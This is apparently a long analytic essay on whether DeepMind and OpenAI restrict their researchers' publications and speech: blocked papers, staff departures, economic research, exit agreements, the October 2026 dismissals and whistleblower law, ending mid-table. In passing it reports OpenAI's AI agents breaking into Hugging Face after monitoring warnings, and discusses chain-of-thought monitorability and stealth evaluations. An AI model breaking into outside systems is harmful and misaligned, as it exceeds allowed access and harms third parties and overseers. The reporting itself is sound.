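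Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recalled that DeepMind had said it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute. DeepMind also pointed out that it publishes hundreds of papers a year. Its scientists, however, were complaining about particular kinds of paper, and a high total doesn't show that those kinds are published. If they wrote 400 papers in a year and the company refused eight, it would still publish 98% of them. But if those eight were the only ones that exposed weaknesses in Gemini, outsiders would learn nothing from DeepMind about those weaknesses.

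### The blocked paper on ChatGPT

The Financial Times also reported that DeepMind had blocked specific papers. Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides* mentions two, one that compared Gemini unfavourably with OpenAI's GPT-4 and one that revealed vulnerabilities in ChatGPT. ITdaily refers to several papers on flaws in other companies' systems. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* uses the phrase "held back", which could mean a delay or a refusal. All three were summarising the same newspaper report, so the differences probably come from their wording.

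DeepMind had a clear commercial interest in blocking the comparison with GPT-4. The ChatGPT paper is harder to explain that way, since bad publicity for OpenAI might have helped Google. Berkowitz and ITdaily both report that DeepMind's motive was to avoid looking hostile. It may have feared that OpenAI would respond with a paper on Gemini's flaws. Whatever the reason, ChatGPT users would have gone without a warning.

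DeepMind replied that it follows responsible disclosure, which gives the other company time to fix a flaw before publication. A team led by DeepMind had done this in 2023 with another ChatGPT flaw, which let the team extract several megabytes of the model's training data for $200. According to SC Media, the researchers told OpenAI on 30 August, OpenAI issued a patch, and the paper came out on 28 November, 90 days after the warning. The researchers wrote that they believed it was now safe to share their findings.

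Responsible disclosure can therefore explain a delay of several months but not a permanent refusal, because the reason for waiting disappears once the other company has fixed the flaw or had a fair chance to do so. To judge DeepMind's reply, an outsider would need to know when the researchers warned OpenAI, whether OpenAI fixed the problem and whether the paper ever came out. The blocked paper may have appeared later, but the accounts of the Financial Times report give no title, author or date that an outsider could use to search for it.

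### Whether the rules cover safety papers

None of these accounts mentions an exemption for safety research, or a rule aimed at it. The review process would probably affect some safety papers more than others. A study of how to supervise future AI systems would usually give rivals little help in building a better chatbot. A comparison showing that Gemini was more likely than GPT-4 to help with dangerous requests would make Gemini look worse than a competing model, which the three former researchers said DeepMind disliked.

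The embargo could also delay such a comparison until Google had released a newer model. If a team had finished a paper on Gemini 2.5's weaknesses in June 2025 and waited six months, the paper would have come out in December, when Gemini 3 Pro was already available.

The most direct account of how review affected safety-related work comes from Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher and first author of the 2020 paper on training data. He left DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. Carlini (2025) wrote in *Career Update* that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing "to just force my way through". He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and direct managers.

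Carlini thinks that research on security flaws should be open by default. He also wants papers to be free of publicity language and legalistic hedging, which suggests that he had faced pressure to rewrite papers as well as delays. He chose not to give specifics, and he does not say that DeepMind refused any paper outright. He pointed out that his list of publications would not have revealed any difficulty. A junior colleague facing the same obstacles might have given up on a paper.

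Carlini published this account under his own name about four weeks before the Financial Times report, so he was not repeating it. He could still have been one of the newspaper's seven anonymous sources, in which case the accounts are not fully independent. He was also joining a competitor, Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic appeared to share his approach of publishing safety research while keeping work on training better models private, but he acknowledged that he had received special treatment and did not know whether others would get the same assurances.

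Carlini did not belong to the DeepMind team that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. That team's public record suggests that it could publish more freely than he could. In the same week as the Financial Times report, DeepMind was promoting *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper by about 30 of its staff. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, commended DeepMind in *Import AI 407* for its honesty about misalignment (Clark, 2025).

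The paper shows that DeepMind was still willing to publish alarming statements about AI in general. It treats AGI by 2030 as plausible and discusses how to guard against a system that works against the company running it. DeepMind has since published a roadmap for such safeguards. But plans for future systems do not make a product already on sale look bad, so publishing them is weak evidence of how reviewers would treat a paper reporting damaging test results for Gemini.

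Rohin Shah, who heads the AGI safety team, discussed such tests in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, speaking for himself and not for Google. He said DeepMind had published papers about its evaluations, probably more than most other companies had. He cited one on dangerous capabilities and a later one on stealth and situational awareness, which concern whether a model can act undetected and recognise its circumstances. He said such papers let other researchers understand the tests and build on them, and that he wanted to keep publishing them "where we can".

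Those three words could refer to company review, dangerous details or a lack of time. Shah did not mention an embargo or a refused paper in that part of the conversation, and the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, did not ask about either. As a current employee and team leader, Shah knows the process well but has reason to be tactful about it. He does support the view that safety papers still get published.

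Wiblin did ask about a related complaint from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a blog on AI. Mowshowitz had criticised the safety report that came with Gemini 3 Pro and suspected DeepMind of leaving out inconvenient information. For example, the report gave no scores for a second cybersecurity test that had been important in ruling out a dangerous level of skill. Shah replied that the test was still being developed. He was confident that it was sound enough for that decision, but its details were likely to change, and DeepMind would then have to explain why the new results were not comparable with the old ones.

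Shah said a test is good enough to guide a decision well before it is robust enough for a paper. Some results also contain information that could help someone build a weapon. So outsiders can't assume that a commercial reviewer removed a missing result. But in the meantime, the public has to accept DeepMind's conclusion without seeing the scores behind it.

Shah and Carlini also differ over Google's caution in public statements. Shah called the company "very paranoid" about them and thought this made them easier to trust than those of Anthropic or OpenAI. Carlini wanted scientists to write what was true without having to phrase it like lawyers. Both may be describing the same habit. Repeated checks make it less likely that the company will have to break a public promise, but they can also delay a paper about a security flaw or make its conclusion less clear.

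Their accounts are compatible if the process is stricter for work that exposes flaws in products, such as Carlini's attacks on models, than for work on general safety methods. That would also fit what the former researchers told the Financial Times. A list of the safety papers DeepMind's staff submitted, with review dates and outcomes, would show whether this is so.

### Researchers leaving DeepMind

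One scientist told the Financial Times that a ban on publishing was a "career killer", because researchers build their reputations on papers. ITdaily reports that the rules were a direct reason for some people to leave. Carlini also said he left partly because it was difficult to get papers approved. The rules and the leadership's attitude to publishing therefore led at least some staff to leave DeepMind, though it is much harder to say how many.

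In August 2026, Nolan reported in Fortune on figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks where technical staff work. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio was about two to one. Across Europe, Africa and the Middle East, DeepMind made 49% of these hires in 2022–23 and 18.6% in 2025–26. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

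Zeki compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. It excluded managers, executives and interns, and it may have missed people who leave little trace online. DeepMind did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Its chief executive at the time, Demis Hassabis, had been more optimistic in Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis says Google’s still winning AI talent*. His view is compatible with Zeki's data, because DeepMind was still hiring more people than it lost.

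Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers said the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. This is plausible, but the figures can't establish it. Nolan gives the hiring ratio for only two quarters, more than three years apart, so readers can't tell when it began to fall. The rules also have no firm starting date. The Financial Times reported them in April 2025, but Carlini described a process that had been getting harder for several years.

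Some departures came before the Financial Times report, including those of Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who left in 2024 to found Reflection AI. Even earlier, Sifted described doubts about what the merger with Brain would mean for people whose research was far from any product. The merger may have led to both the stricter rules and the departures, in which case the two would have coincided even if nobody had left because of the rules.

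DeepMind's share of hires also depends on how fast its competitors grow. If it makes 49 of the market's 100 hires and later makes 49 of 263, its share falls from 49% to 18.6%. According to Zeki's figures, research and engineering staff grew by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic, compared with 27% at DeepMind.

Three current and two former employees gave Nolan other explanations for the recent departures: large cash offers from rivals, the prospect of shares in companies about to go public, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and falling morale. She did not list publication rules among their reasons. A former engineer told her that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products for Google. That change could lead scientists to leave even if they had no trouble getting their papers through review.

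Google had other problems that summer. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's most powerful model in development, was months behind schedule. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) described tensions within DeepMind over delayed models and prominent departures. In August, Dean left with several other well-known researchers to start a company, and on the same day Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory. Any of these events could make a researcher more open to recruitment by a competitor.

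Where the departing researchers went also does not show whether the publication rules were a major cause of their leaving. Carlini expected more freedom to publish at Anthropic, but only for safety and security research. Someone who moved there to train better models could expect that work to stay private. Zeki's published figures do not separate safety researchers from everyone else, or people who write papers from engineers who seldom do. If the rules were a major cause, departures should have risen most among those who publish, starting after the rules took effect. Testing this would require quarterly departure counts for each group and the date when DeepMind introduced the embargo.

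## OpenAI's policy and economic research

At OpenAI, complaints about permission to publish come mainly from people who studied AI regulation and AI's effect on jobs. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, resigned in October 2024, and Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025. Neither has publicly identified a paper that OpenAI refused to release, so their cases are harder to judge than Google's requests to alter papers.

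### Miles Brundage's resignation

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years. In his last role, senior adviser on AGI readiness, he advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. His teams started OpenAI's programme in which outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and led work on the first several system cards, the safety reports that come with new models.

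In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that it was "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me" because OpenAI had become so prominent and people reviewed its publications from so many angles. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own, but for him the constraints had "become too much".

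Policy papers are likely to attract more reviewers than most other papers. If an OpenAI employee proposes that governments license AI companies, readers may take it as the company's position, and OpenAI would itself need a licence. The company's lawyers, lobbyists and press officers all have a reason to read the draft.

Brundage listed six subjects he wanted to work on next, including regulation, the economic effects of AI and government control over computing hardware. He said he had already published on all of them before and during his time at OpenAI, and he did not describe a ban on any subject. But he expected his angle and the speed at which he shared his findings to be "quite different from what's possible in industry". This suggests that slow approval and pressure over emphasis were part of the problem, though he gave no example of either.

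He also had reasons for leaving that were unrelated to review. He wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had also done much of what he set out to do, including telling the executives and the board where he saw gaps. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* later gave only the publishing constraints as his reason for leaving.

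Much of the essay is friendly to OpenAI. Brundage advised most people who could work there to do so and called recent additions to the board a step in the right direction. OpenAI had offered his next organisation money, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it would not review his papers before publication. He had not decided whether to accept. The offer is evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to silence him, although a company may find it easier to tolerate an awkward paper from an outsider than one published under its own name.

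Brundage thanked many people, including Altman and Kwon, for comments on earlier versions of the essay. Those comments may have softened its tone, but he still wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

That week Fortune recalled that Altman had earlier berated Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a 2023 AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Altman was putting pressure on a director with power over his job, whereas Brundage was an employee subject to OpenAI's publication rules.

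### The economic research team

When Brundage left, OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team. Its economists, until recently a sub-team under Pamela Mishkin, moved under Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, whom OpenAI had just hired as its first chief economist.

Cunningham, one of the team's researchers, joined OpenAI as a data scientist in 2023 and moved to economic research in 2024, according to his résumé. He, Chatterji and others co-wrote a study of how people use ChatGPT, so he was able to publish some of his work. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do.

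In December 2025, WIRED published an article about Cunningham's departure. Four sources close to the situation said OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on AI's negative effects, according to the summary quoted in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, a summary of the WIRED article, reports that at least two members of the economics team had quit in frustration, though only Cunningham is named.

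In a farewell message to colleagues, Cunningham described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". The phrase comes from eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which attributes it to WIRED's sources. Landymore changed "advocacy" to "propaganda" and wrote that the team was moving away from real research. The milder version is safer to rely on because it keeps Cunningham's own phrase. A tension between research and advocacy presumably means the team was still doing some research.

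An economist who previously worked with OpenAI similarly told WIRED that the company increasingly published work that glorified its own technology. Landymore does not say whether this person was one of the four sources.

The team's place in the company made such a tension likely. Gizmodo reports that Chatterji answered to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who became known for political damage control. An OpenAI job advertisement, reproduced in Built In's *Senior Economist*, described the team as the company's hub for "understanding and communicating" the economic implications of AI. The job included helping to shape OpenAI's internal strategy and the public debate. An economist in that role might be asked whether a result helped OpenAI, even if the result was sound. None of this establishes that Lehane or his staff interfered with any paper.

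### Kwon's memo and OpenAI's reply

Shortly after Cunningham left, Kwon, the chief strategy officer who had answered the senators in 2024, wrote to staff on Slack. He said OpenAI should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Landymore. Kwon wrote that he was not against discussing such subjects, but that OpenAI was also "the leading actor" putting AI into the world, and people therefore expected it to "take agency for the outcomes".

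The message is the best documentary evidence in the case, because WIRED saw it and quoted it. It confirms that OpenAI's leaders were discussing how the company should handle unwelcome subjects. The passages that eWeek and Landymore quote contain no order to withhold anything.

Its effect would depend on how managers applied it. Suppose the team found that firms using ChatGPT were hiring fewer junior accountants. Kwon might have wanted OpenAI to publish the finding and also pay for retraining, which would be more useful than the paper alone. But a cautious manager could hold the paper until someone had a remedy. Governments and universities would then lose time they could have spent on remedies of their own.

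OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team analysed possible disruption as well as benefits. This may well be true, but it does not answer the complaint, because a team can take on new subjects and still hold back research on an old one.

### Reluctance compared with refusal

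In their accounts of WIRED's article, eWeek, Gizmodo and Landymore do not name a finished paper that OpenAI blocked or say when it did so. Their sources allege that the company became "guarded" or hesitant, which could mean that OpenAI delayed finished results, discouraged researchers from starting certain studies, or both.

A refused paper at least exists as a draft, but the only record of a study that was never started may be a line in a planning document, or a remark in a meeting that the people present remember differently. The manager who turned the study down will usually also have an ordinary reason, such as poor data or a shortage of staff.

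Even a complete list of proposals might not show whether a manager's choices were slanted. If a team had 40 ideas, half of them about harm, and time for eight, a random choice would include two or fewer about harm about 12% of the time. A manager who chose only two could therefore look biased by chance. A slant would be easier to detect over several years, but by then researchers might have learned which ideas their manager liked and stopped proposing the others, which would make the list itself look balanced.

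People inside the team are therefore the best witnesses to this kind of reluctance. Four of them, or people close to them, told WIRED much the same thing, and Cunningham put his complaint in writing to colleagues who could have contradicted him. These accounts make the allegation credible, but they don't establish how many studies OpenAI discouraged or how much those studies would have revealed.

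Brundage's essay gives only limited support to the claim that OpenAI avoided bad news about the economy. He too found it hard to publish, but he blamed the company's prominence and the number of people reviewing its work, and did not say that it was avoiding bad news. He also resigned when Chatterji was only beginning to take over the team.

### The April 2026 jobs framework

In April 2026, OpenAI published a report on jobs that AI might replace, one of the subjects it had allegedly become reluctant to discuss. The report, *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026), sorts more than 900 occupations, which cover nearly all US employment, into four groups.

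| Group | Share of US jobs | Rise in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively higher short-term automation risk | 18% | 0.3 points |
| Likely to reorganise, possibly with fewer workers | 24% | 0.3 points |
| Could grow because of AI | 12% | 0.3 points |
| Less change in the short term | 46% | 0.6 points |

Earlier studies mostly measured exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or help with. Richmond added two questions. The first was whether a person has to stay involved, because the work is physical, depends on a human relationship or needs someone legally accountable. The second was how much more of a service people would buy if AI made it cheaper, which economists call the price elasticity of demand.

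Cheaper work can lead to more jobs or fewer, depending on the elasticity of demand. In a simplified example, AI cuts both the price of a service and the labour needed per unit by 10%. With an elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more, and employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.3, they buy only 3% more, and employment falls by 7.3% (1.03 × 0.9 = 0.927). An occupation falls into the 18% if AI can do much of the work, demand would not grow enough to make up for the labour saved, and people are not essential to the remaining tasks.

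The 18% amounts to about 27 million jobs. Richmond describes the groups as a map of where pressure may appear first, not as forecasts of job losses. ChatGPT use was about three times as high in the high-risk group as in jobs facing less immediate pressure. But unemployment had risen most in the group Richmond expected to change least. Richmond concluded that it was still difficult to link AI clearly to the labour market as a whole.

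OpenAI was therefore willing to publish an alarming number about jobs. This report would be hard to reconcile with a strict ban on the subject, but the allegation was only of hesitation, and a company that held back its worst findings could still have published these.

The press treated the report as good news. Kollmeyer's *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated* presented it as a challenge to gloomier forecasts and reported that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk. Adding the group likely to reorganise raises the share of jobs that could come under pressure to 42%. Both figures come from the same page of the report, so OpenAI did not hide the larger group, but the smaller figure made for more comforting coverage.

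One such report should change a reader's mind only slightly, as some rough numbers illustrate. Suppose a reader starts out thinking that OpenAI is equally likely to be candid or selective in releasing its findings. If a candid company would publish a report like this 90% of the time and a selective one 70% of the time, the reader's estimate of the chance that OpenAI is candid should rise from 50% to 56% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7)). The report would be stronger evidence of candor if it contained something a selective company would almost never release, such as proof that a popular OpenAI product was putting a particular group of people out of work.

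The method allows choices that outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 models estimated the elasticities, which Richmond calls the least directly observed part of the framework. Different instructions to the models could have moved occupations from one group to another. If the team had tried several versions and published the mildest, readers could not tell. There is no evidence that it did, and at least one choice probably increased the 18%. Richmond did not count customers' preference for dealing with a person as a reason a job needs one, which leaves customer service workers more exposed to automation.

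The timing also makes the report a limited test of OpenAI's willingness to publish such work. It came out seven months after Cunningham left and four months after WIRED's article, so OpenAI may have been willing all along or may have become more willing after the criticism. The report also fits Kwon's memo, because it pairs a hard subject with proposed remedies, including retraining and early warning systems for threatened occupations. Chatterji's introduction describes the change as "a force we can shape, not simply observe".

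A run of reassuring papers would not prove that OpenAI was filtering its results, because many economists outside the company also do not expect AI to raise unemployment substantially. In a University of Chicago survey cited by Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026), only 11% of leading economists agreed that it would do so in advanced countries over the next decade. Chatterji told central bankers in 2026 that the feared mass job losses had not arrived, as reported in 杨's *AI会带来失业？* ("Will AI bring unemployment?"), and many economists with no stake in OpenAI would accept that claim. To detect selective release, outsiders would also need to know about the unpublished studies, for instance from a register that lists studies when they begin.

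### Outside economists and OpenAI's data

In OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, the team's economists have since listed layoffs, the distribution of economic power and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, among their interests. They also call themselves a small team that cannot answer every question. Their list makes it less likely that OpenAI has put these subjects off limits, but it doesn't show whether the company would publish unwelcome results about them.

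Independent economists could check the team's work if they had the same data. In June 2026, OpenAI launched the Economic Research Exchange to give some of them access. Its suggested questions include which workers AI is displacing, who is not benefiting from it and whether it concentrates markets in fewer firms. Each project receives a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for a research assistant and approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement.

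The researchers keep control of their study design and analysis, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and coordinate publication through what OpenAI (2026) calls the "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review is for accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". An economist can check whether a draft reveals personal data, but "appropriate context" has no obvious limit. A reviewer could use it to correct a misreading of the data or to request more text on the benefits of ChatGPT. The terms don't cover disagreements between the researcher and OpenAI. Brundage's offer, which also included early access to models, did not require such a review.

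The number of outside critics may also be shrinking. Hashim noted in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas recently left academic jobs to join Anthropic's institute or Google DeepMind. They gain access to information that universities lack, but their employers can review what they write. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, said he hoped AI companies did not want economists merely to promote their views, according to Exame.

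### Economic research as safety research

Research on whether AI is putting people out of work, who gains power from AI, and what governments should do about either counts as safety research in the broad sense. Other work by the same team fits less easily, such as OpenAI's finding, mentioned by Gizmodo, that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day, which is mainly about the benefits of the product. Counting every economics paper as safety research would overstate a company's safety output.

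Economic research is also only distantly related to alignment. A paper on layoffs can help a government plan unemployment benefits, but it will not help an engineer discover whether a model is hiding its behaviour from its testers. Work on recursive self-improvement is more closely related, because how fast AI improves itself affects how much time engineers have to find such problems.

Policy and alignment research may also meet different obstacles in review. Brundage thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to be better done outside a company. A paper on regulation or unemployment can affect how politicians treat OpenAI, while many alignment papers are too technical to have that effect. The complaints from Brundage and the economists are therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI would treat an alignment paper, unless the paper also exposed a fault in one of the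 company's commercial products.

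## What employees may tell outsiders

Many of the complaints about OpenAI came from people who spoke anonymously or waited until they had left. Until May 2024, even former employees were not necessarily free to speak, because OpenAI asked departing staff to sign away the right to criticise it. The company dropped that demand, and by September 2026 its employees were criticising it publicly under their own names. On 1 October it announced that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information.

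### The 2024 exit agreements

A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise someone, in this case a former employer. A confidentiality clause protects particular information, but a non-disparagement clause can also cover an opinion or a true statement based entirely on public facts. In May 2024, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's clause lasted for life and that people who signed it could not say it existed.

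OpenAI could press departing employees to sign an exit agreement because it paid them partly in equity, a stake in the company that employees earn in stages. Once earned, or "vested", equity normally belongs to the employee. Under OpenAI's terms, anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or signed and later broke it, could lose vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

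Altman replied on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in the documents and he had not known about it. Vox then published more company documents, including one from April 2023 that Altman had signed and that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. He had the chance to read that passage before signing, though he may not have studied it.

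Within days, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except those the company had also promised not to criticise. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch credit press coverage for the change and say the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, and it also worried the people who spoke to Fortune about the 20% pledge. Suppose 20 people leave with the same complaint about compute and 18 of them sign. Outsiders hear from two and cannot tell whether the other 18 disagree or have promised to stay silent. The two who speak will probably have the most serious complaints or the least money at stake, so milder complaints disappear from the public record, while praise for the company, which the clause did not restrict, remains.

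The release did not end former employees' duty of confidentiality. A former employee could now say that OpenAI neglected safety but could still be sued for publishing the budget that proved it. In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that sweeping duties of confidentiality kept them from speaking up about the dangers they saw. Sayidali and colleagues explain that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help the signatories because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

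### Opinions, facts, documents and papers

By 2026, OpenAI's employees could express their opinions freely. On 10 September, Mikita Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day, his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, quotes both posts.

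That summer, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for slower development. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, attributes employees' freedom to speak out partly to a shortage of top researchers, which gives those researchers leverage over their employers. According to Geo News (2026), David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team resigned in late September and wrote a scathing article in The Atlantic.

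Internal facts are riskier to disclose than opinions. If a researcher says that a team received 1% of the company's compute, the company may regard the number as confidential, even if the researcher shared no document. This limits what free expression can contribute to a dispute about compute, because outsiders cannot check an opinion such as "OpenAI neglects safety" without numbers that the researcher may not be allowed to share.

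Some facts come out only after something has gone wrong. Two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a congressional letter describes the warning, citing The New York Times. If either employee had published the warning at the time, readers would have learned of the weakness before the attack, but so would anyone who wanted to exploit it.

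Confidential documents, such as budgets, source code and model designs, are the best evidence but the riskiest for an employee to share. Even Anthropic's agreement to give outside assessors employee-like access excludes model architectures.

Employees can share publishable research with anyone, but only after the company has reviewed it. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper about chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. They argued that developers should preserve this reasoning because people can read it to learn what a model is planning. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, so companies can approve such work when it discusses AI in general. But a paper on whether OpenAI's next model would still produce readable reasoning would have to describe an unreleased design.

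Work on safety standards for several companies involves talking to people outside one's own. In August 2026, Balesni and colleagues wrote a proposal that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. Balesni said that he removed company secrets before sharing it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. But a proposal not to build something may suggest that the company is considering it, so an employee who has removed every technical detail can still disagree with the security team about whether a secret remains.

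### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI said in a statement on 1 October that three people, whom it did not name, had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust essential to its work. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The three confirmed their identities a week later in a public letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, and OpenAI used their first names in its reply on 9 October.

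The Journal first reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had dismissed the researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Hindustan Times carries the Journal's later, fuller account, *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR, the nonprofit that Cunningham had joined, conduct a limited investigation, with Korbak as a technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

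On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

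The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, including The Information. Greenblatt denies being the newspaper's source. These denials are hard to test because the messages were deleted. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

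The researchers said OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak said the company cited how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to revoke that access. She said she told the executive immediately when she opened a sensitive message by mistake.

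An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so the public has no clear account of what Wang did wrong. OpenAI also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried an NPR report. The company has not published the policies, the dates or a description of the information. The researchers say they have not received a written explanation either.

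OpenAI has consistently denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. A BBC report carried by KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, says the BBC "understands" that the three lost their jobs for allegedly mishandling information, not for speaking out. The report does not identify the source of this claim. If the source was OpenAI, the report is not independent support for the company's denial.

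Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to his post reported in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The timing is consistent with his account, but also with OpenAI's, since the leak investigation came just before the dismissals. The dismissed researchers were campaigning for readable reasoning and talking to outsiders about it, so OpenAI would have had reason to investigate them whether it wanted to silence critics or find a leak.

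Balesni has allowed for a more innocent explanation, writing that part of him wished it had been "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The freedom the three had in September is also some evidence in OpenAI's favor, since a company determined to punish criticism could have acted on the posts themselves, although that would have made its motive obvious.

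OpenAI did have reason to worry about security. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced charges against an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said staff had complained about weak controls since before ChatGPT. For example, anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many projects. Tighter rules would address those complaints, but that doesn't show that these three researchers broke any rules.

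In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on it, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI used the leak as a pretext to fire him for taking security concerns to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz finds the pretext claim credible. He notes that OpenAI at least told Aschenbrenner what he had supposedly done, and accepts that a company may have legal or ethical reasons for keeping the details of a dismissal private.

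The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking up, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe, so the cautious choice is to avoid them all. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations and that many of its researchers already worked productively with such groups. Clear written rules would reassure staff more than that general statement.

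Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that they set a deadline of 13 November. A letter from individual members of Congress cannot compel an answer. There is no known public reply from OpenAI, lawsuit by the researchers or official finding on the dismissals.

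### Whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws specify who is protected, what information they can report and who they can report it to. A disclosure that doesn't meet all three conditions may get no protection, however serious the danger. The main rules for AI companies differ on all three.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
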